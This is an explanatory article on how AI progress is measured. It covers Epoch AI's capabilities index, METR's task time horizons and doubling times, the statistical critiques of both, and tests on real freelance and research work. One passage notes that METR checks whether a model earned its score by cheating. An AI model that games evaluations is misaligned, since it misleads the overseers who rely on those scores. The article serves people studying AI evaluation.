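Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI had projected the trend for reasoning models from data as of 1 September and expected a best score of about 168 by November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The new score is at the top of that range, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

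Scores also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together as new results arrive. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its score in November. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Part of it may come from a new method of calculation, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI can now put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, which is more useful than a ratio of their scores.

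### What can distort the index

Joining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation but doesn't remove it. A score near 100% shows that a model is well above a benchmark's difficulty, but not how far above. With ARC-AGI's slope, the formula places a model expected to score 99.9% 11 points above one expected to score 99%, though their scores differ by only about one question in a hundred. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. As a safeguard, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them.

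Scores also depend on which benchmarks an index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indexes that keep the general index's benchmark difficulties and slopes but each use only one field's tests. On software engineering, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 167, though Astra has 170 on mathematics. A general index with more programming tests could have ranked Fable 5.1 first. If new benchmarks mostly test mathematics and programming while companies are training hardest on those skills, the index will also rise faster than a broader one would.

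Developers may aim some of that training at the benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that they can optimise for particular tests, which would make the index overstate what their models can do. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their flattering results. Epoch AI tries to counter this by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report results good or bad.

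The estimates for older models are much less certain. To reach back to 2021, Epoch AI accepted some models with only three benchmark scores. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, got 104 points, but the interval runs from 82 to 110, a range equal to more than three years of progress at the pace of the time. For GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the interval is about three points wide. Errors in the early models' scores affect the estimated speed-up, because those scores help set the slower pace of 8 points a year. However, Epoch AI reports that leaving out the data from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

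A subtler problem is that the equal steps come from the logistic curve, not from the scores. With a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each equal one unit of capability. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. That would hardly change the order of the models, but it could change the ratio between two rates of progress.

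### The case for the index

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. Their formula underestimated Claude models' performance on a programming benchmark and overestimated it on one that involves images. Still, results on different benchmarks are surprisingly consistent. Among 15 benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, though some of that correlation arises because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

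A better test is whether the index predicts something outside it. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon, it accounted for 85% of the variation between models. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few of those benchmarks did better than the index, but with data on at most 13 models. Models still need to be tried on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch's standard for employees.

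The index is also fairly stable. When Epoch AI added the older models and recalculated it, no model moved by more than five places in the ranking. It can cover a period in which many benchmarks were introduced and then became too easy, which is one reason METR could use it to judge Anthropic's pace of progress. WinoGrande, for example, can no longer separate the best models, but it still helps to place the early ones, and each harder benchmark extends the scale upwards. This works as long as Epoch AI keeps finding new tests that the best models don't yet pass.

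## How is a doubling time worked out from the length of tasks?

METR's time horizon uses the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with one change. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, instead of inferring it from the models' results. A model's ability is therefore measured in minutes or hours, which can double. The doubling time depends on the tasks METR chooses and the people it times, as well as on the models.

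### Choosing tasks and timing people

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which Kwa, West and colleagues put together 170 tasks, all marked by computer. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. The researchers needed them to measure models from before 2023. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. One is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). Another is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

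To measure how long the tasks take people, Kwa and colleagues had professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt them. The professionals had about five years' experience on average. The study used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human time, so they estimated it.

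A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits a method that works in doublings, because 2 hours is one doubling above 1 hour and one doubling below 4.

Counting only successful attempts probably underestimates how long hard tasks take, since some of the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

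The results also depend on how well the people being timed know the work. METR's contractors have little or no background in each task, like a new employee or freelancer. Kwa and colleagues compared times on some repairs to METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half.

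### From success rates to a time horizon

Each model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and passes back the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at a level that people had reached. They weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its group of similar tasks, so nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

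The researchers then fit a curve to each model's results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

As before, P is the probability of success and σ is the logistic function. The task's human time t replaces difficulty, and the model's 50% time horizon h replaces ability. Each model, rather than each question, now has its own slope β. Fitting the formula finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. The formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dispute this assumption for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

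Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Each doubling then lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6, and the curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and 1.386 / 0.6 is 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 2 hours. That makes it about a fifth as long, or 24 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists similar METR results for a real model, GPT-5, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

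If every model had the same slope, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found something close to this. Their 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days compared with every 207. At that pace, a user who needs 80% reliability on two-hour tasks has to wait about 16 months longer than one who can accept 50%.

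By the same arithmetic, the model in the example has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. That number follows from the assumed shape of the curve, and nobody has measured it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

### What a time horizon is not

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the current chart, says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running all day on a task without finishing it would not lengthen a model's horizon.

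The horizon doesn't measure the amount of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length could mean that a model always succeeds on half of them, or that it has an even chance on each. METR found a mixture of the two for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

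The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a person's job an AI can do. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work for an employer, because most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over months, and results that can't be scored by a program. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and nearly all of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

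### From time horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to measure how fast the horizon grows from model to model. The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. It therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months. These two models alone would give a doubling time of 6.3 months.

Kwa and colleagues use all the frontier models instead. They plot the logarithm of each horizon against the date when the developer announced the model, and fit the straight line

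log₂ h = c + s · T

where T is the date, c is a constant and s is the number of doublings per unit of time. The doubling time is 1/s, which came to 207 days, or 6.8 months. It is a little longer than the figure from the two models because o3 lies above the line.

The error range comes from drawing random samples of the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeating the calculation with each sample. In 95% of cases the doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, but their errors tend to go in the same direction. If a set of tasks contains many that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the slope of the line barely changes.

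Errors in human time can change the slope if they are larger at one end of the scale. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. On the easiest repairs, these estimates were furthest below the times METR's contractors took. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so later models seemed to have improved faster than they had.

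### How the published figure has changed

METR's headline doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four since March 2025. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, for which it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total number of tasks to 228. It also moved its tests to different software, which had only a small effect. The table compares the old and new versions for each starting year.

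| Version | Tasks | Models since | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 170 | 2019 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166–240 days | 3.4× |
| 1.0, models to November 2025 | 170 | 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days | 3.6× |
| 1.1 | 228 | 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | – | 3.6× |
| 1.0 | 170 | 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days | 4.6× |
| 1.1 | 228 | 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days | 6.9× |
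| 1.0 | 170 | 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | – | 10× |
| 1.1 | 228 | 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – | 17× |
| November 2026 update | longer suite (TH2) | – | 3.6 months | – | 10× |

The estimated doubling time fell from 207 to 196 days mainly because of new models, since METR was still using the original task suite. The new tasks then made no difference to the doubling time for the whole period, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models.

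The drop in the doubling time from 196 to 131 days comes from changes in the calculation, not a sudden acceleration in AI progress. About half of it comes from the later starting date. With the old tasks, leaving out models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165. The new tasks account for most or all of the remaining 34 days, though the two versions also cover slightly different sets of models.

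New tasks can change the doubling time because they can raise some models' measured horizons and lower others'. The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out 21 months apart. Their horizons are 4 doublings apart on the old tasks, which gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, and 5.9 doublings apart on the new tasks, which gives 3.6 months.

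METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so that version 1.1 estimates a slightly different quantity. It considers the new suite better overall, but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but this is weaker support than it seems. The interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in version 1.1 are old ones.

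Public accounts have since dropped some of these differences. Newsroom America wrote in November 2026 that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months. The chart had shown a doubling every seven months, and four months is close to the figure that version 1.1 gives for models since 2023.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including plenty that the model fails. Otherwise the horizon depends on how the curve continues past the last reliable data. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which helped for a while. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

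But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. One reason is surely how long measurement takes. Having three people attempt each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined. If people failed as often as they did in that study, about half of those hours would yield no usable measurement.

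Newer models soon reached the top of the scale. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval covers 3.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the pace of version 1.1. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of those are guesses, and the best models now complete nearly all the other tasks.

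On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The 16-hour limit comes from the test, and the models' horizons may be well above it. METR can still tell that a model above the limit is very capable, but not whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60.

A month later the problem affected a safety evaluation. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to set a quick upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not set the limit. Partly on the basis of information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model was probably about as capable as the trend would suggest. Evidence of this kind can't count as separate confirmation that the trend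 has continued.

The chart also omits some models because a full evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks, much of it spent repairing faulty runs and checking whether the model earned its score by cheating. In the summer of 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizon. In March of that year, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected earlier measurements, including those published in January.

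### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling with a new suite, TH2, which it used in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

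This is faster than the 4.3 months of version 1.1, but both the models and the tasks have changed, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026. For models since 2024, version 1.0 had already given 3.6 months and version 1.1 had given 2.9. Compared with those figures, the pace in November was the same or slower.

The length of the horizon is more surprising than how fast it is growing. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the best horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. But she was forecasting results on the old suite, and a horizon on TH2 may not be the same quantity.

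The new suite raises the ceiling but relies more on estimated human times. Errors in these estimates distort the doubling time if METR misjudges long tasks by more than short ones. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 4 hours to 40 in a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. If METR is right about the 4-hour tasks but has estimated the 40-hour tasks at twice their true length, the horizon has only risen from 4 hours to 20, and the true doubling time is 5.2 months. This twofold error is smaller than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated from the spread between people.

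Kinniment and colleagues also model an index called MCI, which gives METR a second way to compare models. The doubling time of 3.6 months refers to the length of tasks, not to this index. As with Epoch AI's index, a doubling of MCI would be meaningful only if the index had a true zero.

Uncertainty about the pace matters less for short forecasts than it did in 2025, because AI's time horizon is now much longer. Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The horizon in November 2026 was 40 hours, about two doublings short of that. Two doublings would take about 7 months at the new pace, ending in June 2027, or 14 months at the old one, ending in January 2028. To check whether AI has reached a one-month horizon, METR will need tasks longer than 167 hours, and each attempt to time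 a person on one will take more than a month of work.

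## Does twice the task length mean twice the ability?

A model whose time horizon rises from 2 hours to 4 can complete tasks that take people twice as long. To call it twice as able, we would have to know how much harder the longer tasks are for AI and whether success on METR's software tasks carries over to other work.

### Is each doubling an equal step?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

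Their approach has three steps. They first estimate how hard each task is for AI from the models' results, as in item response theory. They then fit a curve that converts human time into difficulty, which may bend but may never slope downwards. Finally, they read the curve backwards, by finding the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time and looking up the human time that goes with it. In symbols,

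ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where P and t are the probability of success and the task's human time, as before, α is the model's ability, β is a slope that all the models share and f is the conversion curve. The 50% horizon h is the value of t that makes the right side zero, so f(log₂ h) = α/β. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a single slope for all models.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI, so a model that can manage the 2-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to manage the 30-minute ones, and its horizon can grow almost fifteenfold as a result.

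Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat region and a quarter of a unit inside it. The region runs from 2 to 30 minutes, or 3.9 doublings, so a model needs about one unit of ability to cross it. If the best models gain one unit every 6 months, their horizon doubles about every 6 weeks inside the region and every 6 months outside it. Progress on the chart speeds up between 2 and 30 minutes, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

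A curve that can bend will always fit the data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also checked its predictions. They divided the tasks into five groups, hid one group at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The bent curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures they used to score the predictions. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the period of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the most capable models, the two methods give nearly the same success rates, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

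Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs add less information than they seem to. When a model attempts the same task several times, the runs all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that would happen about 60% of the time.

### An ability score that matches METR's chart

The calculation also gives each model an ability score, α, which doesn't depend on reading the curve backwards. Nguyen and Fithian converted these scores into minutes with the formula 2^(u + vα), choosing the constants u and v to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be exact. The rescaled abilities were visibly closer to METR's chart than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's improved method were.

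They think this happens because a model's ability score depends on its results on every task, while the flat region affects only some of them. The straight-line method therefore gets the abilities about right even where it gets the conversion into minutes wrong. They argue that if the true curve bends, the numbers on METR's chart are better described as abilities than as time horizons.

METR's upward trend doesn't depend on the exact shape of the conversion curve, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. But the ability score, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, is an interval scale, so it has no doubling time. It has been rising by roughly equal steps, and the doubling appears when the scores are converted into minutes.

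Outside the flat region, each doubling of the horizon is a step of about the same size. That is useful in a measure of progress, but it doesn't mean that ability doubles with each step.

### What happens on tasks of weeks or months

Nobody knows whether the steps stay equal on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had data on tasks of up to 30 hours, and they see no reason why the curve should stay straight beyond that. It could flatten again, which would make the horizon rise sharply, or it could steepen. A check that assumes a straight line would not reveal either change. METR's new suite has much longer tasks, so it needs its own conversion curve.

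Cotra gives a reason to expect the curve to flatten. A one-hour task, such as finding why a test failed, is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on what came before. A month of work is easier to divide, and a project that takes several years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If an AI could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, a group of AIs might make progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Going from one-month to two-month tasks would then take a much smaller gain in ability than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

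Cotra doubts that this would work completely. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture, and dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. She also mentions a colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. By that measure, a job that a hundred people can share would count as short, while one that depends on a long chain of reasoning would still count as long.

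Some evidence suggests that horizons already understate what AI can do on certain large projects. By March 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), each of which would take one person weeks or months. Cotra estimates that the horizon on such extremely well-specified tasks was more than a hundred hours, while the best model's horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours.

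### How much the human times matter

METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as an exact number, though it often comes from a few attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty in the November 2026 reanalysis, the intervals around the models' horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

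A change of 10% is small next to the other uncertainties, but it compounds. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, give or take 10%, annual growth is between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, which equals just over four months of progress at the same pace.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every 4 months. If a typical professional would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks, the horizon actually rose from 1 hour to 32. That is five doublings, or one every 3.2 months, so the bias would make progress look slower than it was.

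### The choice of success rate

The data don't establish 50% as the right success rate, and other rates are harder to measure. METR (2026) explains that the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, its midpoint and its slope, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones.

The earlier model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours, a slope of 0.6 per doubling and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If its successor does better on long tasks and equally well on short ones, the best fit might have a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.4. The 80% horizon would then fall by a third, to 16 minutes, even though the successor is no worse at anything. METR would prefer a more flexible curve, but says it wanted a method that people could easily understand and had added the 80% horizon mainly as a check.

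METR (2026) calculates how much this matters in a later note on its modelling assumptions. A few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative assumptions lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argues that the error runs in the other direction, and that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and in his analysis METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty. Averaging over all the tasks gives a shorter horizon, because the hard ones lower it more than the easy ones raise it. However, Nguyen and Fithian's main method also averages over tasks of different difficulty, and for the most capable models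 its success rates are close to those from a straight line, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error. Even if Moss is right, forecasts would change by no more than about a year by his calculation, because the error affects the level of the trend and not its slope.

Another critic thinks METR's measure understates how fast AI is progressing. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people fail at long tasks too, and proposes measuring the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. On METR's data, this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

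The difference comes largely from the geometry of the success curves. Suppose the success rates of the model and of people follow logistic curves with slopes β and β_H. If a better model raises the log-odds of success by the same amount Δ at every task length, its 50% horizon grows by Δ/β doublings, while the point where the two curves cross moves by Δ/(β − β_H) doublings. With slopes of 0.6 and 0.4, the crossing point moves three times as fast, so a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes 2.3. The crossing point moves even faster as the slopes get closer together, and if they are equal the curves never cross. Both doubling times can describe the same models and tasks, but the crossing point is far more sensitive to small errors in the slopes.

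Another worry is that developers could train their models on tasks like METR's. METR has published about 15% of its suite, and most models do about as well on the rest as on the whole. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception. Its 50% horizon falls by 40% without the public tasks, which is equivalent to about three months of progress at the pace of version 1.1. METR traces this to the model's high scores on the machine-learning research problems, and those scores appear to be legitimate. So few tasks are near the limit of a new model's ability that a handful can move its horizon this much. The trend depends on many models over several years, so no single result of this kind could produce it.

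### Doubling times for other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025) looked beyond METR's own task suite. Across nine benchmarks, the median doubling time was about 4 months, close to the pace on software tasks at the time. Individual doubling times ranged from 2.5 months, or 28-fold growth in a year, to 17 months, or about 60% growth in a year.

The horizons themselves differ even more. On its page about time horizons, METR says it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon in one field is a hundred times shorter than in another and both double every 4 months, the first field is 27 months behind. A forecast for law or accounting that starts from the software horizon could be wrong by years, even if its doubling time is correct.

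The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. That was slower than METR's recent trend for software tasks, though METR's suite also includes some cybersecurity tasks.

In some fields, task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Kwa and Cheng found little correlation between human time and AI success when models answered questions about videos, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. This makes sense because someone may have to watch an hour of video to answer a question that is simple once they reach the right scene. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time also predicted AI success poorly in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), a much broader study that uses thousands of workers' evaluations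 of AI on tasks from the labour market.

Doubling times are unstable when task length is only weakly related to difficulty. Suppose a model's success rate at a given task length rises from 50% to 60%, which raises its log-odds of success by 0.41. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the model's horizon grows by a factor of 1.6. If they fall by only 0.1, because long tasks are hardly harder than short ones, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by nearly 17. Success rates are a better way to report progress on such tasks. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some measure of difficulty other than human time may work best.

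### Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Much real work lacks the complete instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's study, Kwa and colleagues found that models performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. The trend looked similar on those tasks, however, so messiness seemed to lower performance without slowing its growth. METR later found that models also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The people responsible for a project may refuse to use code that passes every test.

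The similar trend is reassuring only if it continues, and it might not. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did best. METR rated their designs for AI evaluations "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is real progress, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

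These grades form an ordinal scale, so they can't have a doubling time. Faisal said the update also includes few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims based on benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and said much more work was needed.

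### Tests on real work

Another approach is to test AI on work that people have already been paid to do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects and measures the share on which the AI's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

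This is striking evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that a computer can mark. The score grew 16-fold in about 13 months, so the formula gives a doubling time of 3.2 months. That is very close to METR's latest figure for software, but the match means little because the result depends on which measure is used. Over the same period, the odds of success grew 27-fold, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 months, while the share of failed projects fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. The score also can't keep doubling every 3.2 months, because it would pass 100% in about four months.

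The index also doesn't show how far the failures fell short. A nearly finished design may save a client a good deal of time and an unusable one wastes some, but both count as failures.

Models look less capable in Epoch AI's test on its own work. Hong and colleagues graded six models by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

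Two models with similar index scores were 17 points apart on the test, which is a reason not to convert a benchmark result into an amount of useful work. Epoch AI has run the test only once, so it cannot yet show how fast models are improving. Its tasks also come from a single research organisation, while those in the Remote Labor Index come from many clients, so the two tests can easily give different impressions of the same model.

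Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sweeping conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam also uses the models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate their horizons on METR's chart, which come out 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

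OpenAI says that its models do less well on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. But part of the 33-fold gap could arise because the two sets of figures may be based on people with different levels of experience. METR times people who are new to the work, and on repairs to METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own experienced staff would need, adjusting for that difference alone would reduce the gap to about 2 to 7 times.

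Naam also responds to several objections, including that some of the real tasks may be impossible. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to this. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible regardless of length, perhaps because the model lacks a password or a document, it has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that more than halves the horizon. If over a fifth are impossible, even a model that completes all the others has no 80% horizon.

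The dispute about pace matters more than the one about level. If the gap stays at 33 times, or about five doublings, then at METR's latest pace real work inside OpenAI would reach any given task length 18 months after the benchmark does. If the real-world horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark's, that delay gets longer each year. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show which is true, particularly when the models and the tasks people give them change together.

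### Comparing the measures

The table lists these results alongside the figures for compute and benchmark scores. A dash means the source gives no error range. The range for the nine benchmarks shows how much they differ from one another, not a margin of error.

| Measure | Domain | Period | Doubling time | Error or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notable AI models | Since 2010 | 5.6 months | – |
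| Epoch Capabilities Index | Mixed benchmarks | Since September 2024 | None: no true zero (14 points a year) | – |
| METR 50% horizon, 2025 paper | Software | 2019 to April 2025 | 6.8 months | 5.5–7.9 months |
| METR 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Software | From 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5–5.3 months |
| METR horizon, longer suite | Mostly software | Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | – |
| Length at which AI is more reliable than people | Software | Same as a 6.8-month METR trend | 1.9 months | – |
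| METR's cross-domain study | Nine benchmarks | Up to 2025 | About 4 months (median) | 2.5–17 months between benchmarks |
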